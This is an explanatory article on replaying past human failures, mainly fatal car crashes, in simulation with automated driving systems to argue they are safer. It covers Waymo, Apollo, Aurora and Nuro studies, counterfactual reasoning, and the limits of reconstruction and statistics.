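# Replaying past human failures as evidence that an AI system is safer

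## What a replay is and the argument built on it

A replay is a test in which researchers take a past human failure, such as a car crash, a missed tumour or a break-in to a computer network, and run the event again with an artificial intelligence (AI) system replacing or assisting the human. They then check whether the harm still occurs. Companies and researchers use the results to argue that the AI system is safer than the people it would replace or assist. Replays are used in medicine, aviation, cyber defence and driving, and the plainest examples come from driving.

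Suppose a speeding driver runs a red light at a junction and kills someone in a car that is crossing on green. The police measure the skid marks, photograph the scene and take statements. From these, engineers work out where each car was in the seconds before the crash, how fast it was going and what colour the lights were. They load all this into a simulator and replace one driver with driving software. *Replaying real life*, from the driverless taxi company Waymo, shows a fatal crash of this kind, which Waymo ran twice with its software in a different car each time. In the speeding car, the software only has to obey the speed limit and stop at the red light, but in the other car it has the right of way and has to notice that the other driver is not going to stop.

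The reconstruction is the rebuilt account of the event. For a crash, it consists of positions, speeds and signal timings; for a missed diagnosis, it may be the stored images, and for a network breach, the logs. The failure record is the set of past crashes, missed diagnoses or breaches that researchers draw their cases from. They usually report the prevented share, which is the fraction of replayed failures in which the harm does not occur with the AI. If the software avoids 30 crashes out of 50, the prevented share is 60%. A crash that still happens, but at a lower speed, does not count towards it, even if everyone survives.

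### Three ways to rerun a failure

In the simplest form of replay, which needs no computer, an expert reads the report of what happened and judges whether a given technology would have helped. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, did this with a database of investigated crashes. They assigned each crash to categories of driver error, such as failing to recognise a hazard, to identify the errors that automated cars must avoid. An expert can do this for a technology that nobody has built yet, but has to assume how well it would perform. An expert who assumes that an automated car always sees pedestrians will conclude that it would have saved the pedestrian in the report.

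In an open-loop replay, researchers feed recorded data to the actual AI system, and the recorded events do not react to what it does. This matters little for a stored X-ray, since the image would have been the same whoever read it. It matters more for driving, because if the software brakes, the other cars in the recording carry on as if it had not. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider only the first second or so after the car changes its action. They reason that drivers need about a second to perceive and react, so the people nearby would have had little time to respond anyway.

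In a closed-loop replay, the surroundings react to what the software does. When the software slows down, the other driver may brake or swerve, so the simulator needs a model of how people behave just before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a model in which the simulated driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, makes an emergency response and then collides. Closed-loop replay is closer to real traffic, but more of it is invented, because there is no record of how the other driver would have reacted if the software had been driving.

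Much driving research uses replays that are only partly open-loop. The software's car moves freely through the simulated scene, and its sensors pick up what they would from its new position, but the other vehicle stays on a fixed path. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes such a procedure. The replay is still open-loop in the most important respect, because the other driver cannot respond.

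Researchers can also alter a case so much that it stops being a replay. Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, in *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, distinguish real cases used as they are, real cases with some values changed or filled in, and synthetic cases drawn from statistics about traffic and crashes. A synthetic case may be a good test, but it isn't a replay because it has no direct link to anything that happened. For real cases, Wimmer and colleagues strongly recommend running the simulation first without the new technology and then again with it. Otherwise, a difference between the police file and the simulator could be mistaken for a benefit of the technology.

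### Other evidence, and why people reach for replays

Three other methods address the same question. In a crash-rate comparison, analysts compare the actual crashes per mile of automated and human-driven cars. In a randomised trial, such as those of AI in cancer screening, researchers randomly assign which cases get the AI. In silent running, the AI works on live cases beside a human, but nobody acts on its output. These cases are new, and most end well, whereas a replay starts from cases already known to have ended badly. Only the crash-rate comparison and the trial let researchers observe harm with the AI in use.

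Developers of automated cars apply the same reasoning to events in which a human stepped in to prevent a possible software failure, as well as to human failures. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how, when a trained operator takes over from the software in a test car, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

Replays are attractive mainly because severe failures are rare. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, the study behind Waymo's example, cite estimates that automated cars would have to drive more than 10 billion miles in the United States to support statistically significant statements about fatal crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, call it a paradox that the crashes people most want to prevent are the ones they rarely observe.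 With records of past fatal crashes, researchers can test the software without waiting for new ones and before it carries any passengers.

Replays are also easy to grasp. A rate per million miles means little to most people, but a jury or a minister can follow the story of a particular driver who ran a red light. Engineers like single cases because a rerun that goes badly points to something they can fix. The vividness also seems to be a drawback, though, because one convincing rerun doesn't show how often such crashes happen.

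### What would have happened otherwise

Every replay ends in a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Courts have long assessed such statements with the "but for" test. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that Open Casebook reproduces, treats conduct as a factual cause of harm when the harm would not have occurred without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, the majority describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. A replay does much the same on a computer, but it replaces the human with a specific AI system that has its own patterns of behavior.

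The court's example is a car accident in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure was a but-for cause of the collision, so software replacing either driver might have prevented it. A prevented crash therefore does not show that the replaced driver was to blame, and anyone who adds up the crashes prevented by replacing each driver will count some of them twice.

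The test can also miss a cause. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, gives the example of two children whose stones hit a window at the same instant. If only one child had thrown, the window would still have broken, so neither throw passes the test, although most people would call both causes. The test also misses a cause that has a backup, as when the second child throws only if the first does not. On the road, two cars might run the same light from opposite sides, each fast enough to kill. Researchers who replace one of the drivers will find that the victim still dies, and they will record no benefit from correcting a deadly error.

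The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned counterfactuals into a three-step procedure. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) calls the steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the hidden conditions from what happened, action means changing the actor and nothing else, and prediction means working out the outcome. The steps apply to the red-light crash as follows.

1. **Infer the hidden conditions.** Nobody measured the speed of the car that ran the light, the grip of the road or the moment at which either driver noticed the other. Davis (2013), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, treats crash reconstruction as an instance of Pearl's method. If a car skids to a stop over a distance s, its speed at the start of the skid was √(2fgs), where g is the acceleration of gravity and f is the friction of the road. Davis lets f range from 0.45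 for worn asphalt to 1.0 for new concrete. A 30-metre skid then fits any speed from about 59 to about 87 km/h. Davis keeps the whole range, as a probability distribution that the evidence narrows, and does not pick one value.

2. **Change the actor.** The researchers remove one driver and insert the software. The weather, the road, the timing of the lights and the other car stay as they were. This is less simple than it sounds. If the human was speeding and the software keeps to the limit, the software's car may reach the junction several seconds later, and the crash disappears through timing alone.

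3. **Predict the outcome.** The simulator runs forward from there. Suppose the software is in the car with the green light, travelling at 60 km/h on a road with f = 0.7, and the danger becomes visible 40 metres before the point where the two paths cross. In Davis's braking model a car needs vt + v²/(2fg) to stop, where v is its speed and t the reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a common assumption for human drivers, it needs about 45 metres and reaches the crossing point at roughly 30 km/h. With half a second it needs about 29 metres and stops well short.

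The first step is needed because a counterfactual has to use what can be learned from the outcome. Asking only how the software does at junctions like this one would leave that information out. Pearl gives the example of a player who bets on a fair coin, guesses heads and wins a dollar. Heads and tails were equally good guesses before the toss, but after winning, the player knows that the coin landed heads and that tails would have lost.

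Zhang and colleagues find the same gap in driving "world models", which are learned simulators that generate the video a car's camera would record. Such a model normally receives the history before the critical moment (H) and a new action (a′), and produces a likely future, written p(Y | H, a′). The counterfactual is p(Y<sub>a′</sub> | H, F⁺), where F⁺ is the footage of what happened next. If a car pulled out of a side street in that footage, it has to pull out in the replay too. A model that never receives F⁺ can generate a smooth, plausible video in which the car never pulls out. Even with all three steps in place, the answer depends on the model used. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that this dependence is strong and includes how the model handles factors nobody observed.

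### From a prevented share to "safer"

A prevented share describes past cases. Inferring from it that an AI system is safer than people requires roughly six premises.

1. **The reconstruction and the simulation are faithful.** The rebuilt event has to match the real one wherever a difference would change the result. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) is doubtful about crashes rebuilt from written reports, and considers it unclear whether such simulations are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

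2. **The AI does better than a fair comparison human.** The comparison human is the real or modelled person whose result in the same event stands beside the AI's. The person originally involved is a poor choice. That person failed in every single case, because failing is how a case enters the record, so an AI that prevents anything at all comes out ahead.

3. **The replayed failures represent those to come.** Li and colleagues describe crash records as sparse, noisy and under-reported. Roads, diseases and methods of attack also change after the record closes.

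4. **New harms do not cancel the gain.** New harms are those the AI causes in situations that a human would have handled safely. An automated car that cannot continue may slow down or stop before its driver takes over, and Connected Automated Driving's *EU Flagship project explores the diverse impacts of automated driving* (2026) mentions this as a possible source of new types of accident.

5. **People and opponents do not change their behaviour in ways that undo the gain.** Wimmer and colleagues point out that drivers who get too many needless warnings switch the system off. A computer attacker who learns how a defence works has every reason to try something else.

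6. **The AI had no knowledge of the outcome.** An AI that learned from accident reports, or from descriptions of a famous attack, may already hold the answer to the case that researchers give it. The name for this is temporal leakage.

If all six hold, the AI is safer, at least for the kind of work and the kind of harm in the replays. A bad reconstruction or leaked knowledge makes the prevented share wrong. If any of the other four fails, the conclusion can be false even when the prevented share is right.

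New harms show this most clearly, because Davis's way of counting makes the gap visible. Davis considers all conflicts, meaning traffic situations that end in a crash unless someone brakes or steers urgently. For each conflict, let h₁ be 1 if it really ended in a crash and 0 if not, and let h₂ be the same for the changed world. The number of crashes that the change saves is then

Σ(h₁ − h₂) over conflicts that ended in a crash + Σ(h₁ − h₂) over conflicts that did not.

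The first sum counts the crashes prevented, and the second, which is zero or negative, counts the crashes caused. Davis was studying what would happen if drivers kept to the speed limit, and could plausibly set the second sum to zero because a slower car needs less room to stop. Software that replaces the driver might cause new crashes, so its second sum can't be assumed to be zero. A failure record contains only the conflicts that ended in a crash, so replaying more of it, however carefully, can't provide an estimate of the second sum.

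A replay of past crashes omits new crashes the software would cause in other conflicts, and these can outnumber the crashes it prevents. Suppose human drivers crash in 100 of 100,000 conflicts. Software that prevents 90 of those crashes has a prevented share of 90%. If it also crashes in one in a thousand of the 99,900 conflicts where the humans avoided crashing, it causes about 100 new crashes, and the total rises from 100 to about 110.

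## Rerunning fatal car crashes with a driving system at the wheel

The red-light crash comes from a replay of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Scanlon and colleagues, all from Waymo, describe the work in enough detail for a reader to follow the cases from the police files to the results, which makes it a good worked example. This was early work that used the company's software as it stood in February 2021, and Waymo knew of no earlier published study of how automated cars would perform in situations that had led to fatal crashes by human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven far enough for a direct comparison, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that they have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

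### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. The researchers stopped at 2017 because the files on later crashes might have been incomplete. They asked the state and the local police for reports, scene diagrams, photographs and witness statements, and for surveillance footage and data from the cars' crash recorders where these existed. They received usable material for 92 crashes. They excluded one of these because the road had changed so much since the crash that Waymo had no map to run it on, which left 91.

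The researchers then looked at the first two parties to collide in each crash, or at the only party if a vehicle crashed alone. This gave them 166 candidates for replacement, and they ruled out 75:

- 56 were not ordinary passenger vehicles. They were 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, four cyclists, four heavy vehicles and two vehicles with trailers, and Waymo's software drives none of these.
- 19 were outside the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions that the developers designed the system for. Either Waymo had no suitable map of the route, for instance because it led into a private driveway, or the speed limit was above 45 mph (72 km/h), which was then the ceiling for Waymo's driverless cars.

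That left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes. (The number 91 comes up twice by coincidence.) Both vehicles were eligible in 19 of the crashes, so the researchers ran those twice and replaced a different driver each time.

Each exclusion seems fair, but about a third of Chandler's fatal crashes were never simulated. The results therefore cover only crashes in which a Waymo car could have replaced a human driver, not all of the city's fatal crashes. For example, five of the 91 crashes with usable records involved only a single motorcycle, and replacing car drivers with software would not have helped those riders.

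The researchers used every available crash from one small area because national databases, though larger, mostly cover other roads. Chandler has a higher proportion of crossing-traffic crashes than the rest of the Phoenix area, and the Phoenix area has more pedestrian crashes and fewer single-vehicle crashes than the rest of the country. Using local crashes meant the researchers didn't have to guess how to reweight the national data. But the set is small, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that a developer who judged a system by these crashes alone would risk tuning it to them.

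### Putting the software into the crash

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes. Its engineers did not know that they were working for Waymo or what the reconstructions were for, so they had no reason to favor the software. They produced a single version of events for each crash.

Each party was then classed as either the initiator, whose unexpected move starts the conflict, or the responder, who must react to it. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic and an oncoming car hits them, the turning driver is the initiator. These roles do not assign legal fault. The simulation tests whether the software would create the danger in the initiator's place and whether it can cope with the danger in the responder's place.

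To keep a crash from disappearing through timing alone, Waymo uses a procedure called alignment, which has six stages:

1. Load the reconstruction into the simulator.
2. Find where the original driver was during any attempt to avoid the crash.
3. Remove that attempt, and work out how the driver would have carried on if the other party had not been there.
4. Find where and when the two paths would have overlapped if neither party had reacted to the other.
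5. Run the software along the same route without the other party, and shift its timing so that it would reach the overlap at the same moment as the other party.
6. Move the software's car back along its route until the other party is out of sensor range, put the other party back in, and let the simulation run.

Suppose the original driver was going 60 mph in a 40 mph zone. The software's car travels at 40 mph but starts earlier, so that the two vehicles would still collide if the software didn't react to the other vehicle.

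This makes the test harder for the software and changes what it measures. A strict counterfactual would count a crash as prevented even if the two vehicles never met, whereas alignment tests how the software responds when they do. That seems more useful for predicting future performance, although some of these encounters might never happen in reality. Scanlon and colleagues mention that a driver's decision to turn may have depended on the oncoming car's behavior, such as speeding. The same driver might not have turned in front of a car that kept to the limit.

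The researchers had to adjust the timing method for some initiator crashes. If the original driver had run a red light, the software would have stopped and never reached the overlap, so they gave it a green light while they worked out the timing. They switched the light back to red for the actual run. If a vehicle had drifted off the road by itself, they matched the moment when the drift began.

Several of the researchers' choices made the test harder for the software. In the simulation, the other party never braked or swerved, even if the real person had. If a light had turned from red to green as the vehicle approached, the software was given a green light the whole way, which kept its speed up and left it less time to react. If a light had turned amber at an unknown moment, the researchers tried the possible timings in half-second steps and kept the worst outcome. They also ran every case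 five times, because driving software and simulators can behave differently from run to run, and again kept the worst outcome. The repeats made almost no difference, and no case ended in a crash on some runs but not others.

Other features of the set-up may have helped the software. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, with no occasional lapses. The map included trees and buildings, but the reconstructions mostly lacked other traffic, so pedestrians rarely stepped out from behind a van or a bus. The roads were dry in every crash.

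When a collision still happened, the researchers estimated its severity. For collisions between two vehicles, they calculated how abruptly each vehicle changed speed and the direction of the force. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, they used the speed and angle of impact. They converted these figures into a probability of serious injury using statistical models of past crashes, and used the probability for the party at greater risk. They did not estimate deaths, because survival depends on factors such as underlying health that are difficult to model. Finally, they classified each simulation as avoided, mitigated (a collision with a lower injury risk than the original), unchanged or exacerbated.

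### Results for initiators and responders

The software did not make any of the crashes worse. The table gives the other outcomes by type of crash.

| Type of crash | Software as initiator: avoided | Software as responder: avoided | Mitigated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | none | 0 | 0 |
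| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

Much of the perfect score for initiators follows from the way the software works. Thirteen of the 52 original drivers had run a red light. Software that stops at red lights will not repeat that mistake, and this is clear without a simulation. Ten more had drifted out of their lane or lost control. Human drivers often do this because they are drunk, drowsy or distracted, which software can't be. An automated car would leave its lane for some other reason, perhaps a faulty sensor or a mistake about where the lane is. A replay of a drowsy driver's crash doesn't include that cause, so the software can't fail that way in the replay.

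The 24 cases in which the initiator pulled out or turned at an intersection without waiting for a safe gap are a somewhat better test, because the software has to detect the approaching vehicle, judge its speed and wait. But a car that waits far too long still passes every time, because the simulation doesn't penalize hesitation.

The responder results are more informative. The software avoided all ten pedestrians, nine of whom were crossing without right of way and one of whom was jogging along a 45 mph road. In the two head-on cases, it braked in one and moved over within its lane in the other. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, just setting off on green in another and travelling at a steady speed in the third. In all three, the software drove much as the original driver had.

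In 20 of the 32 crashes that it avoided as responder, the software needed no emergency manoeuvre, which the researchers define as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. Gentle braking can be enough because two vehicles on crossing paths collide only if they arrive at almost the same moment. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, and detects a red-light runner four seconds before the two would collide. If it brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, a fifth of the emergency threshold, it arrives a little more than half a second late. By then, a crossing car at the same speed has moved about 10 metres further and is out of the way. The example also suggests that a crash is not always harder to avoid when the other driver fails to react, since the two cars might still have collided if the red-light runner had braked as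 well.

Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some of the human responders may not have slowed down in the same way because they were distracted. They accept that inaccurate reconstructions and the missing traffic could also be part of the explanation. If a reconstruction gives the software a clear view for one second longer than the human had, slowing gently can be enough to avoid what was an emergency for the human.

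Without those 20 cases and the three rear impacts, 16 remain, and the software avoided 12 of them, or 75%. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the Chandler crashes, reports the same totals. In that analysis, a model of an always-attentive human driver avoided 10 of the 16.

In all four mitigated crashes, another vehicle turned left across the path of the software's car at the last moment. Nine of the responder cases were of this kind, so the software fully avoided only five of the nine. The benefit in the other four varied widely. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, in which a motorcyclist turned in front of the car, the impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. Waymo announced that its software "completely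 avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes" apart from those in which another vehicle struck its car from behind. That is accurate, but the 100% combines avoided crashes with crashes that still happened, including the motorcyclist's.

### How much 91 simulations can support

With so few cases, chance matters. If the software's true failure rate as an initiator is p, the probability of 52 successes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>52</sup>, which drops to 5% when p is about 5.6%. Zero failures in 52 cases is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 5.6%. For responders, the 95% interval around 32 out of 39 runs from roughly 67% to 91% by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples. For the nine left-turn cases, the interval runs from about 27% to 81%, which is too wide to show much.

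These intervals assume that the cases are independent random draws from the crashes the software will encounter in future, and that each simulated outcome is correct. Neither assumption quite holds. The Chandler cases are every usable crash from one place and one decade, not a random sample. The figure of 32 out of 39 therefore has no sampling error as a description of those crashes. The interval matters only when someone uses the figure to predict the outcomes of other crashes, and it then assumes that the mix of crashes will be similar.

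It is also doubtful that the cases are independent, because the same software drives in every simulation. A single flaw in how it predicts left-turning vehicles could cause failures in several cases, or go unnoticed if few vehicles in the set turn left. Scanlon and colleagues say that the software avoided some intersection crashes by small margins, and that slightly different positions or speeds could have changed the result in either direction. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the intervals, though it's hard to say by how much.

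The researchers caution readers not to take the study as a "comprehensive safety impact estimate", because its crashes are ones that human drivers had in this area and may differ from those that a large fleet of automated cars would have. They note that people might misjudge what an automated car is about to do or behave differently around one, and that such a car might start crashes for reasons specific to automation. They also left the uncertainty in the reconstructions and in the software's performance for later work.

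Axios' *Waymo study*, a news report on the research, called the research helpful but not definitive. It contrasted the results with a 2020 study by Mueller and colleagues, which estimated that automated cars' better perception would prevent only about a third of crashes. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the one-third estimate is for cars that see better than people but otherwise drive much as people do. Waymo's software also obeys speed limits and traffic lights, which accounts for a good part of its success in the initiator role.

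### Replays by other developers

*How would autonomous vehicles behave in real world crash scenarios*, a larger replay study from China published in 2024, tests Apollo, a driving system from the technology company Baidu. The researchers reconstructed 453 crashes from a database of filmed accidents and replaced each of the 596 passenger cars in turn with one driven by Apollo, so many crashes appear twice, as in Chandler.

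High-definition video covers the whole lead-up to each of these crashes, so the researchers had more information than a police report provides. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, which draws on the same database, explains how to calculate a car's speed from video. An analyst picks two reference points a known distance apart and counts the frames a car takes to travel between them. If a camera records 25 frames per second and a car covers 10 metres in 15 frames, the car is travelling at 60 km/h. Crash-reconstruction software then supplies details such as acceleration and orientation.

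Apollo avoided the crash in 363 of the 596 simulations, or 61%, and reduced the injuries in the other 233. The researchers found that in those 233 cases the software was following traffic rules and reacting to a human driver's abnormal behaviour. This resembles the Chandler results, where the software failed only as a responder.

Waymo's system avoided 84 of 91 crashes, or 92%, across both roles, compared with 61% for Apollo, but the studies don't establish that Waymo's system was much better. A different mix of roles would not fully explain the gap, since Waymo's software avoided 82% of crashes even as a responder. The crashes themselves could explain it, because Waymo's set consists of fatal crashes on dry, mapped American roads with limits of 45 mph or less, while Apollo's consists of crashes in China that happened to be filmed. The simulators also differed. Other findings of the Apollo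 study may be more useful to a developer than the 61%. The researchers identified 15 scenario features that significantly affected the result and seven specific situations in which the system could not avoid a crash.

Researchers can also vary the conditions of a replayed crash. *Efficient Safety Testing* does this with rear-end crashes in which Apollo drives the car behind. The researchers changed the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes, producing 60,480 scenarios. These are no longer replays, but unlike a single rerun, they can show whether the system succeeded comfortably or by luck.

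Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has published replays in much less detail. It studied 32 fatal crashes involving tractor-trailers between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, of which 29 were relevant to its planned business, according to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). Writing for the company in *Preventing fatal collisions*, Beuse (2023) says its software would have prevented all 29. The software replaced the initiating vehicle in each crash, so this result is comparable to Waymo's 52 out of 52 and has the same weakness. By the same calculation, 29 successes out of 29 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

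Beuse says Aurora trained its software on thousands of variations of standard crash types and also built variations of the Dallas–Houston crashes. This is a sensible way to develop a truck, but if the software was trained on close variations of the 29 crashes before the replay, its perfect score may be partly due to temporal leakage.

Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) covers 14 fatal crashes on a Californian motorway, with the software in various positions. It concludes that the software "would not have caused" any of them, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them all. Aurora also states that details may differ between the original and simulated crashes. In one original crash, a car hit a pedestrian who was attending to a broken-down vehicle. In the simulated version, Aurora's truck joins from a slip road and has to merge with other traffic while avoiding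 the pedestrian. That may well be harder, but it differs from what happened. Transport Topics, a trade publication, reports that Aurora has since simulated crashes that led to large court judgments against trucking companies. Such cases probably interest customers and insurers, but the size of a court award is an odd basis for choosing a sample to estimate safety.

A more demanding design comes from Nuro, a Californian developer of automated driving systems. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) used 205 scenes recorded by dashboard cameras and by volunteers' cars with recording equipment, after excluding scenes they could not reconstruct well. The software replaced only the responder, so it got no credit for obeying traffic lights in the initiator's place. Of the 205 scenes, 103 had ended in a collision and the rest were near misses, which gave the software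 a chance to crash where the human had not. The software had 26 collisions, against 103 for the original drivers and an expected 68 for a model of human responders.

Roy-Singh and colleagues also looked for conflicts that the software would start. They reran it on recordings of about 250,000 miles from Nuro's test vehicles and found six conflicts with some risk of a collision. The probabilities added up to about two expected collisions, most of them without injury. Some of that risk may be an artefact of open-loop replay, since the model of how other drivers would have reacted only partly corrects for it.

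All of these companies chose their own cases, and each reported on its own software except Baidu, whose system appears in work based on a university's crash database. A common set of crashes would make the results easier to compare. *TRACE* (2026) is a step toward one, with 52 scenarios that its developers derived from American crash records and placed on maps of the actual roads. Anyone can download the scenarios, which run in the open-source driving simulator CARLA.

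## How faithful the reconstruction and the simulator are

The result of any replay depends on the first premise, that the rebuilt event and the simulator match reality wherever a difference would change the outcome. Even a small difference can change it. Suppose the software takes over a car that the reconstruction puts at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), and an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. The car travels 5.4 metres during the software's 0.3-second reaction time, then another 22.8 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. It stops after about 28.2 metres, so the crash counts as avoided.

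If the real car was going 5% faster, at 42 mph, it needs about 30.8 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at roughly 7 or 8 mph. At the original speed, the car also crashes if the obstacle was 2 metres closer, the software takes slightly more than 0.4 seconds to react, or the road allows braking of only 6.4 metres per second squared. Few police files establish a speed to within 5% or a position to within 2 metres.

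A yes/no outcome from one reconstruction doesn't show how close the case was. A car that stops 1.8 metres short is scored the same as one that was never in danger, and a 7 mph bump counts as a failure just as a full-speed impact does.

### Where the errors come from

The Chandler reconstructions mostly left out the surrounding traffic, and this omission favours the software wherever a missing van would have blocked its view. Scanlon and colleagues could rule out trees and buildings as the reason the software failed to avoid four left-turning vehicles, but they could not rule out other traffic.

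Unknown signal timing can make the software look safer or less safe than it is, because the timing determines whether the software stops at a junction or drives through. Waymo kept the worst outcome when the timing was unknown, which biased the result against the software. Errors in speed and position can favor or disfavor the software. They can change the outcome of a single case, but they should partly cancel over many crashes.

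Waymo simulates its sensors' range, field of view and delays, and checks the simulation against recordings from real sensors. But the simulated sensors always perform at their average level. In the braking example, suppose the software reacts after 0.2 seconds on nine approaches out of ten and after 1.2 seconds on the tenth. The average is 0.3 seconds, so a car simulated with that average stops every time. The real car would hit the obstacle on one approach in ten, at about 32 mph. Scanlon and colleagues assume that the software's performance varies less than a human driver's, since software can't be drunk or drowsy. That is plausible, but it can't be tested in a simulation that uses average sensor performance.

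Other road users who do not react to the software's car usually make the software look worse. Drivers often brake or swerve just before a collision, so Scanlon and colleagues regard an unresponsive driver as a conservative assumption. The effect can be large in replays of recorded drives. Once the software's car leaves its recorded path, another vehicle may change lanes straight into it. Roy-Singh and colleagues found 376 conflicts started by other road users in the 250,000 miles of recordings from Nuro's test vehicles, and attribute the high frequency to these departures from the recorded path.

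The error can also favour the software, because a vehicle on a fixed path never swerves into the space the software is about to use. Aviation replays have a similar problem, because their results depend on how pilots respond to an alert.

The software in the replay may not be the software that later carries passengers. Waymo replayed the Chandler crashes with its February 2021 version. Later versions are probably better on the whole, so an old replay probably understates what the current system can do. But an update that fixes one behaviour can make another worse, so the replay could also overstate current performance. Developers can rerun the crashes with every release, but passing is weaker evidence if they have kept adjusting the software until it passed those same crashes.

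### From a verdict to a probability

When researchers don't know a speed in the original crash, they can run the replay at many speeds. In probabilistic resampling, they assign probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain quantity, then draw one value for each. They check that this combination still produces the original crash with the human driver, then run the software on it. After many draws, they report the share of software runs that end in a collision.

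In the braking example, suppose the car's speed is normally distributed with a mean of 40 mph and a standard deviation of 2 mph. The car hits the obstacle if its speed is above about 41.4 mph, so the probability of a crash is 24%. A single run at 40 mph would have shown the crash as avoided.

The 24% reflects uncertainty about the original car's speed, which had one actual value that nobody knows. It does not mean that the car would crash on one day in four. A sensor that occasionally reacts late is a different kind of uncertainty, because it would still react late at times even if engineers knew everything about the past event. Under the European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers should aim to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Better evidence, such as data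 from a car's crash recorder, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but engineers can only estimate the aleatory kind.

Resampling takes a lot of computing. The uncertain quantities differ from crash to crash, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, and there can be many of them. Six quantities with ten values each make a million combinations. *Safety Evaluation Using Counterfactual Simulations* (Yang, 2023) uses a machine-learning method that chooses which simulations to run next based on the results so far. The method needed almost 50% fewer simulations than a standard sampling method.

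Resampling also accounts only for the errors that researchers think to vary. If the simulated brakes work better than real ones in every run, adding more runs won't correct the error. Independent mistakes in 72 reconstructions tend to average out, but a mistake in the simulator affects all 72.

Nuro's method, which Roy-Singh and colleagues call "fractional collisions", also accounts for how severe a collision would be. A program, whose output people check, classifies the conflict as one of 32 types, identifies the initiator and the responder, and marks the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the danger. The method then simulates many possible responses starting at that moment, with reaction times and braking drawn from data on human drivers. For each response, it calculates whether the two parties collide and how severely, and it weights the results by their probability.

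In one example, a cyclist rides past a stop line into the path of a car. The method estimates a 20% chance of a collision with an injury, a 30% chance of a collision with damage only and a 50% chance of no collision, so the scene counts as half a collision. Analysts can add up these fractions over thousands of scenes, which lets a developer detect a change in risk long before a collision occurs.

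Roy-Singh and colleagues vary only the human response but note that the same sum can include other uncertainties. In the braking example, suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian and only the car's speed is uncertain. With their severity thresholds, the 24% splits into a 4% chance of contact below 5 mph, a 17% chance of an injury-causing impact between 5 and 15 mph, and a 3% chance of something worse. A developer would want to know about that 3% chance, but a result recorded only as "avoided" would leave it out.

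The software can also look better when severity is taken into account. In the 16 Chandler conflicts that needed an emergency response, it avoided 75% of the collisions. Scanlon and colleagues later calculated that it removed 93% of the serious injury risk, a larger share because some of the remaining collisions were much slower than the originals.

### Testing a simulator on events with known outcomes

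A probability is accurate only if the model that produces it is, so researchers also test their models on events whose outcome they know. Wimmer and colleagues recommend one such test, which is to run the simulation without the new technology. If the simulated human does not crash where the real one did, something in the reconstruction is wrong.

Roy-Singh and colleagues applied three checks to each scene. The reconstruction had to reproduce the collision or near miss that happened, the method had to give the real outcome a probability above zero, and a responder who never braked had to do at least as badly as the real one. Of 82 scenes from cars that volunteers had driven with recording equipment, 81 passed. Of the dashboard-camera scenes, about 17% were poorly reconstructed, and roughly a tenth of the rest failed a check for other reasons, such as a vehicle outline that was too small.

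They then compared the total number of predicted collisions with the real number.

| Scenes | Real collisions | Predicted by the method | Predicted if the responder never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 from volunteers' cars | 17 | 17.2 | 34 |
| 168 from dashboard cameras | 131 | 78.7 | 141 |

The match within 1% in the first row overstates the method's accuracy. The method predicted about two collisions of the most severe kind when there had been none, and about three damage-only collisions when there had been seven.

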